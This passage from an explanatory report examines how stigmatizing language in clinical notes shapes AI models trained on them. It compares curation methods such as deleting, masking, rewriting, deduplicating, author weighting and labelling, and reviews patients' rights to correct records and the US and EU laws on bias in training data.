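All the notes came from one Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012, and the models were much smaller than current language models. The models predicted death and wrote no text, so the experiment could not show whether deleting stigmatizing language stops a model from describing patients with suspicion.

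No other team appears to have replicated the study. *The Impact of Stigmatizing Language in EHR Notes on AI Performance* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is a conference paper by the same researchers on the same question. Its abstract says that removing the language can "significantly improve" accuracy and fairness, a stronger claim than these results justify.

### One sentence under each method

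The stigmatizing version of the invented emergency note includes this sentence about the woman with foot pain: "Refused admission, insists she has to get home to her kids." The facts in it are that a doctor offered to admit her, she said no, and she gave a reason. The table shows what each method would do to the sentence.

| Method | What the model trains on | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the note | Nothing | The pain score, the missing insulin and everything else in the note |
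| Delete the sentence | The rest of the note | The offer of admission, her answer and her reason |
| Delete words on Liu's list | "admission, insists she has to get home to her kids" | Her refusal, so she now seems to have been admitted |
| Replace both harsh words with a blank | "___ admission, ___ she has to get home to her kids" | Whether she accepted |
| Keep the words but don't train the model to predict them | The full sentence as context | No facts, but the doubt is still visible |
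| Rewrite neutrally | "Declined admission; says she needs to be at home with her children" | The doctor's doubt, which might have had a good reason |
| Remove copies | The full sentence, once | A later refusal that somebody recorded in the same words |
| Give the author a quarter of the usual weight | The full sentence, with less effect | Most of the effect of everything else this doctor wrote |
| Label the language | A tag for doubt and blame, then the full sentence | Nothing, if the tag is right |
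| Add her own account | The full sentence, then "I asked to come back in the morning because nobody could stay with my kids" | Nothing, but somebody has to ask her |

### Dropping, deleting and masking

Dropping every note that contains a listed word is the easiest method, since it needs only a word search. In Liu's data it would remove 24.2% of the notes on Black patients, 22.4% of those on White patients and 19.3% of those on Asian patients, using the higher of the two totals. The breakdown by type of note suggests that it would remove physicians' notes most often, since 25.8% of them contain a listed word, compared with 1.1% of radiology reports. A model trained on the remaining notes would have less information about the patients whom doctors describe most harshly.

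Deleting single sentences keeps more of the record but can create a false pattern. In the earlier hypothetical archive, 1,000 patients in each of two groups turned down a treatment, and doctors wrote "refused" for 600 in Group A and 300 in Group B. Suppose a detector finds 90% of the sentences with "refused" in both groups. The developer can either delete them or change "refused" to "declined":

| Treatment of the archive | Recorded as turning down treatment, A and B | "Refused" as a share of those, A and B |
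|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1,000 and 1,000 | 60% and 30% |
| Sentences deleted | 460 and 730 | 13% and 4% |
| Sentences rewritten | 1,000 and 1,000 | 6% and 3% |

Deletion falsely makes Group A look much more willing to accept treatment than Group B. It also raises the ratio of the groups' "refused" rates from two to more than three, even though the detector worked equally well for both groups. Rewriting keeps the facts and leaves the ratio at two.

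Masking deletes single words or replaces them with blanks. Liu's deletions, one form of masking, show why relying on a word list alone is risky, because removing "refused" can reverse a sentence's meaning. A placeholder avoids this reversal but still leaves out information.

A third form leaves a word such as "claims" in the text but skips it when the training program scores the model's predictions. This hides no facts and should make the model less likely to write the word. But the model still uses it to predict what comes next, so it could learn that less pain relief tends to follow the word. The method therefore targets what a model writes more than how it responds to a harsh note.

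*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) offers some support for working with single words. It reports that filtering individual tokens removed unwanted abilities from models with less damage than dropping whole documents, and that the method took little compute and tolerated imperfect labels. However, the goal there was to keep the model ignorant of certain subjects, whereas a hospital wants its model to learn that a patient went home without treatment, but not the insult that came with it. The paper also calls filtering a blunt instrument, because a classifier can miss text whose influence is hard to trace.

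### Rewriting

To rewrite an archive, a developer has to find the stigmatizing passages, write a neutral version of each, and check that the facts haven't changed. Models seem to be good at writing neutral versions but poor at finding the stigmatizing passages.

Columbia Nursing describes a 2025 study that gave ChatGPT 140 notes from two urban hospitals, with an average of two stigmatizing passages per note. ChatGPT found only about half of the stigmatizing language, but its rewrites scored between 2.7 and 3.0 out of 3. *Poor Detection, Strong Rephrasing* (Zhang, Scroggins and colleagues, 2025) appears to report the same study. It identifies the model as ChatGPT-4o and the notes as records of birth admissions, and reports a precision of 0.41 and occasional hallucinations. At that precision, if the model found half of the roughly 280 passages, it also flagged about 200 others by mistake.

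The rewriting scores sensibly covered neutrality, clarity and faithfulness to the original, but an average close to 3 can hide a few serious errors, and a faithful rewrite can repeat a false claim. The study shows that a 2024 model could usually produce a decent neutral sentence. The researchers did not train a model on the rewritten notes, so the study does not show whether training on such sentences makes another model fairer.

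A larger test is under way in home health care. *Identifying and Reducing Stigmatizing Language in Home Health Care* (Zhang, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan to compare three ways of rewriting sentences. The first replaces listed terms with human-approved synonyms, the second deletes the offending part of a sentence and generates a replacement, and the third uses language models. Each method will offer four versions of a sentence. Five reviewers will choose among them, and a second group, including nurses and a patient, will rate how neutral the results are and whether they keep the meaning. The team expects to finish in April 2027. It is designing the system for nurses to use as they write, but the results would also help anyone who wants to rewrite an archive.

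Checking the rewrites is probably the main expense. In the earlier example of a million sentences, a detector flagged 67,000. A person who spent 30 seconds on each would need about 560 hours, or 14 working weeks. That is affordable for a hospital system training its own model, but much less so for a collection the size of GatorTron's 290 million notes.

A rewriter cannot restore a reason that the doctor never recorded, which was also true when Huang's models rewrote notes before choosing a treatment. A careless rewriter might invent a sympathetic reason, which would add a false statement to the record.

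The closest evidence that rewriting training text can change a model is the triage experiment by Guerra-Adames's team, which neutralized references to sex but not the tone of the text.

### Copies and authors

Removing duplicates requires no judgement about tone. A program looks for long runs of words repeated within a patient's record, as Steinkamp's team did in Philadelphia, and keeps only the first copy of each. In the earlier example, where copy-forward spread "non-compliant" from 5 notes to 50, this would bring the count back to 5.

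The reason for removing duplicates is Kandpal's finding that a model is far more likely to reproduce a passage that is repeated in its training data, though repetition may matter less for how the model describes new patients. Removing duplicates also leaves the first copy of a harsh sentence in place. A nurse may record "refused breakfast" in the same words on three mornings because it happened three times, so the program that removes duplicates should keep short entries and those with new dates.

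Developers can also reduce some authors' influence by multiplying the training error on those authors' text by a weight below 1. With a weight of 0.25, a sentence changes the model's parameters about a quarter as much as usual. In the California district where 5% of teachers made nearly 35% of the discipline referrals, a weight of about one-tenth would reduce those teachers' share of the training signal to 5%.

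Liu's study comes closest to testing what happens when authors are treated differently, though it deleted words rather than changing weights. It defines central clinicians by shared patients, not by how they write. Central clinicians also wrote about 341 notes each, compared with 236 for the others, so they had more chances to use a listed word at least once.

A better rule would use each author's rate of stigmatizing language, adjusted for the kind of patients they see. Without that adjustment, a developer would give less weight to the staff of an addiction clinic, who may know the most about treating addiction. A cap on each author's share of the training data is safer because it doesn't require calling anyone biased.

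### Labels and the patient's own account

Labelling keeps stigmatizing language in the training data but marks it as stigmatizing. A developer puts a tag such as "stigmatizing: doubt" or "neutral" before each passage and trains the model on the tag and text together. When someone uses the model, the program begins the input with the neutral tag so that the model continues in the style it learned to associate with that tag.

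*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of labelling general web text for toxicity. One added a numerical toxicity score to each training text, and the other added a sentence stating whether the text was toxic. On one set of prompts, the average toxicity of the model's output fell from 41.4 out of 100 to 22.0 with scores and 19.0 with sentences. On a second set, designed to provoke toxic replies, it fell only from 31.2 to 28.3 with scores and 30.1 with sentences. The labelled models were also slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

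Labels for clinical notes would be less reliable than labels for abusive web posts. If most of a detector's flags were wrong, the model would learn that the label "stigmatizing" often marks an accurate account of a serious illness. Human-checked labels would avoid this but take as much work as human-checked rewrites.

Of these methods, only adding the person's own account can deal with a false statement that is politely worded. If the woman whose note says she "enjoys wine most evenings" has disputed it in writing, training a model on both at least exposes it to the disagreement. A developer would place each person's statement close enough to the disputed passage for the model to process them together, and repeat the statement wherever the passage was copied.

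Patients' own accounts are hard to collect. A hospital can't easily ask people about notes written fifteen years ago, and some have since died. The patients who answer will probably be healthier, more fluent in the language of the record and less afraid of the institution than those who don't. If only their accounts dispute what doctors wrote, the other patients will look less credible by comparison. The developer should therefore check which patients contributed before adding their accounts to the training data.

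### The case for keeping the text

Harsh words often report real events, which is the strongest reason to leave the text alone. One of Liu's test notes describes a man who fell down some steps, lost consciousness and was "very combative" when he woke. He later died. Deleting "combative" raised the model's predicted chance of death from 48% to 60%, which made the prediction correct, and Liu and colleagues present this as a benefit. But sudden aggression after a blow to the head can be a sign of brain injury. A doctor would want to know about it, and a model that interpreted "combative" correctly would predict a higher risk because of it.

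This is a good argument against deleting the language but a weak one against rewriting it. "Woke confused and hit out at staff" is more useful than "combative" and doesn't blame the man. A rewriter could use that wording only if the rest of the record supported it.

Filters can also remove text about the people they are supposed to protect. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) ran seven common filters over samples of web text and counted how many sentences about people of different sexes and origins each filter removed. A list of sexual terms removed 4.2% of sentences naming Western women and 2.3% of those naming Western men. For people from formerly colonized countries and minorities, it removed 3.0% of sentences naming women and 1.6% of those naming men. Two of the three filters that score toxicity also removed clearly more sentences about women than about men.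 Two filters for writing quality removed more sentences about men, and one of these removed 44.6% of the sentences about Western men and 33.1% of those about Western women.

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, extended this work to transgender people. Among sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged, the list of sexual terms accounted for 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. A list of slurs accounted for a slightly larger share of the sentences mentioning cisgender people. Because the comparison leaves out sentences that no filter flagged, it doesn't show how much more often filters remove text mentioning transgender people overall.

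Two linguistics students reviewed a sample of 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of the filtered content. The sample deliberately included many sentences for which the automated systems gave different results, so the true error rate is probably lower. A toxicity filter flagged one sentence explaining how to examine a wart, and an annotator objected that removing it would deprive people of health information.

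These findings apply in part to institutional records. The word lists differ, but a filter that ignores context still removes the most text about the subjects its words are associated with. A hospital that ran a web filter over its notes could lose much of its gynaecology and urology text, because lists of sexual terms also catch harmless mentions of body parts. A list like Liu's would instead remove text about addiction medicine. A developer can detect these losses by comparing how much text the filter removes for each group of patients, and can avoid most of them by rewriting the flagged language instead of removing it.

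The third argument is that a model has to be trained on bad text to recognize it. Li and colleagues trained models with one billion parameters on clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse. Models trained on more 4chan text were better at detecting toxic language. Those with 10% toxic text wrote more toxic output than models trained only on clean text (49.5 against 41.4), but their toxicity fell much more when the researchers tried to reduce it. With an instruction to be respectful, they scored 29.1, against 32.1 for the clean-text models. With weak steering, which shifts a model's internal calculations away from toxicity, they scored 16.3, against 36.3. The benefit shrank when the share of toxic text rose above 10%.

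Li and colleagues also cite earlier work by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, in which filtering out toxic text made models worse at identifying toxicity and at answering questions in most fields. Developers of clinical models should take this result seriously, but there are three reasons to doubt that it justifies leaving notes unchanged.

- Most clinical models start from a general model that has already read plenty of harsh text, and ordinary BERT needed no pretraining on clinical notes to become a good detector.
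- Abuse on 4chan is blatant, and the researchers scored it with a standard toxicity tool. That tool would probably give "claims foot pain is 9/10" a low score, so nobody knows whether steering could find and suppress this kind of doubt.
- The measure of success was what the models wrote. A clinical model can write politely and still recommend too little pain relief.

A hospital can also train a detector on the labelled original sentences and train the model that drafts notes on the rewritten ones.

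Researchers quoted by TechTarget, which covers health technology, also object that rewording notes neutrally leaves the underlying prejudice in place. The objection applies equally to training data, because a politely worded archive still records any biased decisions, which developers have to examine separately.

### A procedure for a team about to train on records

The mark at the end of each step shows whether its main support is a test on records or clinical notes, a test on other text, or an argument.

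1. Decide whether the model needs free text. If it will only predict events such as readmission, coded data may be enough, and it contains far fewer judgements. (Argument)
2. Keep the original archive under restricted access, make every change in a copy, and log the changes. Otherwise nobody can undo a bad rewrite or study the original language later. (Argument)
3. Remove copied passages within each patient's record, but keep entries that record a new event. (Test on other text)
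4. Label several hundred passages from the archive and measure the detector's errors on them, including for each group of patients. A detector that worked well at another hospital may not work well here, as Landi's tests showed. (Test on records)
5. Ask clinicians and people whom such records describe to review a sample of the flags and agree on rules for difficult words. Haldar and colleagues argue for giving affected communities a role in building these tools. (Argument)
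6. Rewrite the confirmed passages and delete nothing automatically. The rewriter should keep every event, symptom and stated reason, and add none. The Columbia study supports the quality of such rewrites but not their effect on a model. (Test on records, for quality only)
7. Count important events, such as declined treatment and missed doses, before and after the changes. If the count for any group has moved, the curation has changed the facts. (Argument, with support from tests of web filters)
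8. Before the full training run, train small models on the original notes, the rewritten notes and a randomly trimmed copy, several times each. Liu's results are hard to interpret largely because they lack such repeats and a random control. (Argument)
9. Give the finished models matched notes that differ only in tone, or only in the patient's race or sex. Compare what they recommend as well as what they write, and report missed cases separately from false alarms. Huang's tests show that tone can change a model's recommendations. (Test on clinical notes)

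A team with little money should start with steps 3, 4 and 9. If step 9 shows no difference between models trained on the original and the rewritten notes, rewriting the whole archive is probably not worth the cost.

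## Correcting records at the source, and what the law requires

Rewriting an archive can remove expressions of doubt and blame, but it doesn't correct false statements that are politely worded. In one US survey, a patient who had been sober for six years complained that their medical record still listed them as a social drinker, and that new doctors believed it. No filter for tone would flag "drinks socially," and a normal blood test would be consistent with social drinking or sobriety. The patient can get the record corrected only if they see the note and someone at the hospital acts on their request.

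### What patients find in their notes

That example comes from *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors in Electronic Health Record Ambulatory Care Notes* (Bell, Delbanco and colleagues, 2020), which reports a 2017 survey of patients at three US health systems. Of the 22,889 patients who had read at least one note, 21.1% reported a mistake, and 42.3% of those (about one in eleven of all readers) called it serious. In what appears to be the same survey, about 10% of patients felt judged or offended by a note, roughly half the share who reported a mistake.

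Some of the errors made patients seem at fault even though the wording wasn't harsh. One patient's notes recorded "missed appointments" that, according to the patient, the clinic had cancelled. A nurse practitioner wrote that another patient no longer wanted weight-loss surgery, which the patient said was untrue. Such cases were a minority. Of the 356 very serious mistakes that the researchers could classify, 27.5% concerned diagnoses, 23.9% medical history, and 6.7% social history.

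Nobody checked these reports against other evidence, and *Assessment of Patients' Ability to Review Electronic Health Record Information* points out that some reported errors may be disagreements with the clinician. Only 21.7% of the invited patients answered Bell's survey, and patients with a complaint may have been more likely to reply.

Patients also miss errors. Among those with a master's degree or doctorate, 25.6% found a mistake, compared with 12.0% of those with a high school education or less. Educated patients may be better at reading their notes, which probably don't contain more errors than other patients' notes. If hospitals rely on patients to find errors, the remaining errors will mostly be in the records of people who have less education or never read their notes.

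Reading stigmatizing notes can also drive patients away from care, and patients who leave are unlikely to request corrections. Boston University's *Among Pregnant Patients With Substance Use Disorder, Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Notes* (2026) describes a survey in which such language made women with a history of addiction and pregnancy less willing to engage in care.

### Guidelines for writers

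*Guidelines for Patient-Centered Documentation in the Era of Open Notes* (Vanka, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed recent advice on wording. Its ten guidelines are drawn from four focus groups with 27 people: eight patients, five physicians used to sharing their notes, seven medical educators and seven trainee doctors. Several guidelines concern tone, such as avoiding "claims", "refuses" and "poor historian". Participants also advised leaving out compliments such as "pleasant".

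Two of the guidelines deal with accuracy. One is that clinicians should verify a patient's history before recording it again, which would stop some errors from spreading through copy-forward. A patient in one group suggested that clinicians read the history aloud, ask "Is that right?", and invite the patient to send a message about anything wrong. The other is that clinicians should write down what they said in the visit and say what they write. The patient can then recognize a false account of the visit.

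The advice isn't always safe to follow word for word. Participants offered "did not tolerate" as a neutral phrase, but in medicine it usually means that a treatment caused side effects. Using it for a patient who turned down a drug would make the record less harsh but false. Their insulin example is much better because it identifies a problem the next doctor can try to solve: the patient can't take insulin most days because he has nowhere to refrigerate it at work.

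Vanka and colleagues call the guidelines preliminary. They stopped while new groups were still raising new points, and they did not test whether following the guidelines improves notes.

### Whether clinicians change how they write

The evidence that training changes real notes is thin. *Promoting Stigma-Free Language in Type 2 Diabetes Care Among Primary Care Clinicians* (Joiner, Agapiou and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized pilot in which 12 clinicians watched a video about stigmatizing language and nine others watched one about communication in general. Attitudes towards avoiding the language improved by 1.19 points on a seven-point scale in the first group and 0.21 in the second. Intentions to avoid it did not differ significantly. The trial was about what clinicians say in appointments, and it did not measure their later speech or their notes.

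Konnayil, Varanasi and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Shape Care*, tested 69 first-year medical students before and after a one-hour workshop. The students got better at spotting biased wording, including the word "claims", but the study had no control group and did not follow them onto the wards. Habits on the wards may undo the training. *Beyond Words* cites an earlier workshop whose students found that their clinical supervisors expected something different from what the students had been taught.

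Letting patients read their notes may reduce stigmatizing language more than a workshop does, because clinicians then write knowing that the patient may read it. *Changes in Documentation After Implementing Open Notes in Mental Health Care* (Meier-Diedrich, Blease and colleagues, 2025) compared notes from three German psychiatric clinics, 453 written before patients could read them and 423 written afterwards. Raters scored each note from 1 (feature absent) to 3 (present). The average score for demeaning language fell from 1.60 to 1.21, and for stigmatizing language from 1.32 to 1.10.

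However, the study had no comparison clinics and only ten clinicians, all volunteers. In addition, the later notes came from the patient portal, where clinicians could paste a note unchanged or adapt it for the patient. The internal record, which a developer would probably train on, may therefore not have changed.

Patient access can also make notes less informative. In surveys reviewed by *Does Patient Access to Clinical Notes Change Documentation?*, around half of US primary care physicians said they left out terms such as "non-compliant" or changed how they recorded sensitive information. In Sweden, 22% of mental health clinicians and 67% of a small group of oncologists said they wrote less candidly. These figures are self-reported. The notes from Irvine were all written after US patients gained access, and clinicians were still adding "refused" to drafts that lacked it.

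Changing the software avoids having to persuade each writer. Gogia and colleagues report that New York City's public hospitals are replacing "substance abuse" with "substance misuse" in commonly used note templates and screening forms. "Misuse" still implies the patient is a little at fault, but one edit to a template changes every later note that uses it. Haldar and colleagues cite a test of an inclusive-language prompt for AI note-writing software but give no results. The home care system that will suggest wording to nurses is still in development.

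### Rights to correct a record

Patients, parents and former pupils have a legal right to seek corrections to records. In the US, a regulation under HIPAA, the main federal health privacy law, covers medical records (45 CFR 164.526), and regulations under FERPA, the federal law on pupils' records, cover school records (34 CFR 99.20–99.22). In the EU and UK, Article 16 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data of all these kinds.

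| | US health records | US school records | EU and UK personal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can ask | The patient | A parent, or the student from age 18 or on entering college | The person described |
| Grounds | Inaccurate or incomplete | Inaccurate, misleading or a breach of privacy | Inaccurate or incomplete |
| Time to respond | 60 days, with one 30-day extension | A reasonable time | One month, with a two-month extension for difficult cases |
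| After a refusal | The patient can add a statement of disagreement | A hearing, then a statement if the school still refuses | A complaint to the regulator or a court case |

A US hospital can also refuse to amend information it did not create, unless the originator is no longer available. If a false sentence has been copied from one hospital's records to another's, the patient may therefore have to ask the hospital that first recorded it to correct it.

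In the US, a new HIPAA rule on patients' access to health records takes effect on January 19, 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report by the GAO, Congress's audit office. Hospitals will have 15 days instead of 30 to provide records and must comply by mid-July, 180 days after the rule takes effect (Pennic, 2026, *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*). Faster access will help patients find errors, but the 15-day deadline doesn't apply to correcting them.

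Most US child protection files fall outside both federal laws. States must let people appeal an official finding of abuse, but a parent may have no comparable way to challenge a caseworker's description of her manner. In England, a care leaver can use Article 16 to request corrections to any part of the file.

### When the disputed statement is an opinion

If a teacher calls a pupil defiant in a report and the parents disagree, the school can say that the report accurately records what the teacher thought. The US Department of Education says parents can use the amendment procedure to challenge wrongly recorded facts, but not a grade, an opinion or a substantive decision. UK law defines inaccurate data as "incorrect or misleading as to any matter of fact". The UK regulator's guidance adds that a record should make clear that an opinion is an opinion and, where appropriate, whose it is.

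The EU's highest court allowed slightly more scope for correction in *Nowak*, a 2017 case about an exam script. It held that an examiner's comments are the candidate's personal data as well as the examiner's, and that a candidate could seek correction if the comments did not accurately record the examiner's evaluation. A patient could similarly object if a summary turned "I wonder whether she is drinking" into "drinks heavily", though the corrected record would still show the doctor's suspicion.

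There are good reasons to keep an opinion that turned out to be wrong. A later doctor may need to know why a colleague withheld a drug, and a patient who complains needs the original words as evidence. Adults who grew up in care also want to know what social workers believed when removing them from their parents. But an opinion left in the file can keep influencing readers, especially those who never open the patient's reply. Vanka's participants suggested writing assessments in the first person ("I'm worried about..."), which at least makes them easy to recognize as opinions.

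Many disputed sentences combine an opinion with a fact and leave out another fact. The woman in the invented emergency note would probably fail if she asked the hospital to remove "non-compliant" because it is unfair. If she went without insulin because her insurance had lapsed, she would have a stronger case that the note is incomplete without that reason. Adding the reason would also do more than removing the word to change how a doctor or a model interprets the missing insulin.

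### How far a correction travels

If the hospital agrees with her, the US rule requires it to identify the affected records and attach the correction or a link to it, but not to delete the original sentence. Copies of the sentence in later notes count as affected records if someone finds them, but a colleague's paraphrase is easier to miss.

The hospital must also make reasonable efforts to notify anyone she names, and anyone else it knows has the information and might rely on it to her disadvantage. Another hospital covered by HIPAA must amend its own record when it receives this notice. The GDPR similarly requires an organization to tell recipients about a correction unless doing so is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

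The US duty to correct records doesn't extend to de-identified research data, which HIPAA does not protect. If a collection like MIMIC already contains a patient's note, the hospital has no obligation to update it there, and researchers who have downloaded the collection can't tell which patient she is. European law still protects data that can be traced back to a person, but it allows countries to restrict the right to rectification where exercising that right would seriously impair research.

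None of these rights expressly requires a developer to retrain a model. In Europe, whether a developer must do so may depend on what the model has retained. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. If someone could prompt a model with the woman's name and get back "non-compliant with insulin", as Ronaghi's team did with other memorized text, she might have a claim against whoever controls the model. If her note had only made the model slightly more likely to generate text blaming other patients, that tendency would not be data about her that she could correct.

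Her correction could still reach the next model if the developer takes a fresh copy of the archive and includes the amendments. A program that exports only clinical notes could easily leave out a patient's letter stored elsewhere in the system. A developer can prevent this with little effort by exporting each amendment alongside the passage it disputes.

### Duties on those who use decision tools in the US

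The rights above depend on one person noticing one statement, but discrimination law can apply to a pattern across thousands of records. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination based on race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in federally funded health care. A 2024 regulation under it, 45 CFR 92.210, applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools". Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care Decision Support Tools* explains that the term covers software as well as paper flowcharts for triage.

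Since May 2025, hospitals and other covered organizations have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use inputs measuring any of those characteristics, and to reduce the resulting risk of discrimination. A model that processes the phrase "52-year-old woman" arguably uses such inputs. The words "claims" and "refused" do not measure a protected characteristic, so a hospital could complete this search without considering tone. The duty applies to the organization that uses the tool, and a developer that receives no federal health funding may have no duty under the rule.

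The regulation appears to remain in force, but a court ruling and a new federal rule have weakened the law around it. HHS (2026), the US health department, announced in June 2026 that the "core protections" remain in effect. In October 2025, however, a federal court struck down parts of the 2024 rule concerning gender identity. It held that the department had exceeded its authority by reading the ban on sex discrimination as covering gender identity (judgment quoted in Federal Register, 2026). A transgender patient harmed by a model trained on misgendering notes would therefore find it harder to rely on the rule.

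KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) explains that the new 2026 federal rule ends the department's use of disparate impact under Title VI, the civil rights law on race, color and national origin in federally funded programs. Disparate impact means that a practice puts one group at a disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended it. A typical example would be a model that rates Black patients as less credible because it was trained on old notes, even if nobody at the hospital intended that result. Section 1557's ban on racial discrimination comes from Title VI, so the change will probably make a legal claim over such a model harder to bring, although the text of 92.210 still requires hospitals to look for risks of discrimination.

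### The EU AI Act

Article 10 of the EU AI Act addresses the problem more directly because it regulates training data. Developers of "high-risk" systems must examine their training, validation and test data for biases that are likely to harm health, affect fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. They must take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. The Act mentions cases where a system's outputs influence its future inputs, which would include a model whose drafts are added to the records used for later training. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete for the intended purpose.

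High-risk uses include emergency triage, deciding eligibility for essential public services, and evaluating pupils' learning. Medical devices containing AI are also high-risk if they need an outside safety assessment. The list doesn't name tools that score families for child protection agencies. Software that only drafts or summarizes notes may also fall outside the high-risk category, because the Act exempts some systems that do narrow or preparatory tasks, unless they profile people. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, including publishing a summary of their training content, but Article 10 does not apply to those models on their own.

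Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 10 would apply from August 2, 2026 to the listed high-risk uses and from August 2, 2027 to high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. A developer has to check the amended timetable before treating Article 10 as binding. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models, which began in August 2026, do not make Article 10 apply earlier.

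None of these laws mentions stigmatizing language. A company that trained a triage model on clinical notes would still struggle to show that it had examined the notes for bias, as Article 10 requires, if it had never compared how they describe different groups. But the Act does not specify what kind of examination is enough, so the company could argue that it only had to count the patients of each sex and ethnic group in the data.
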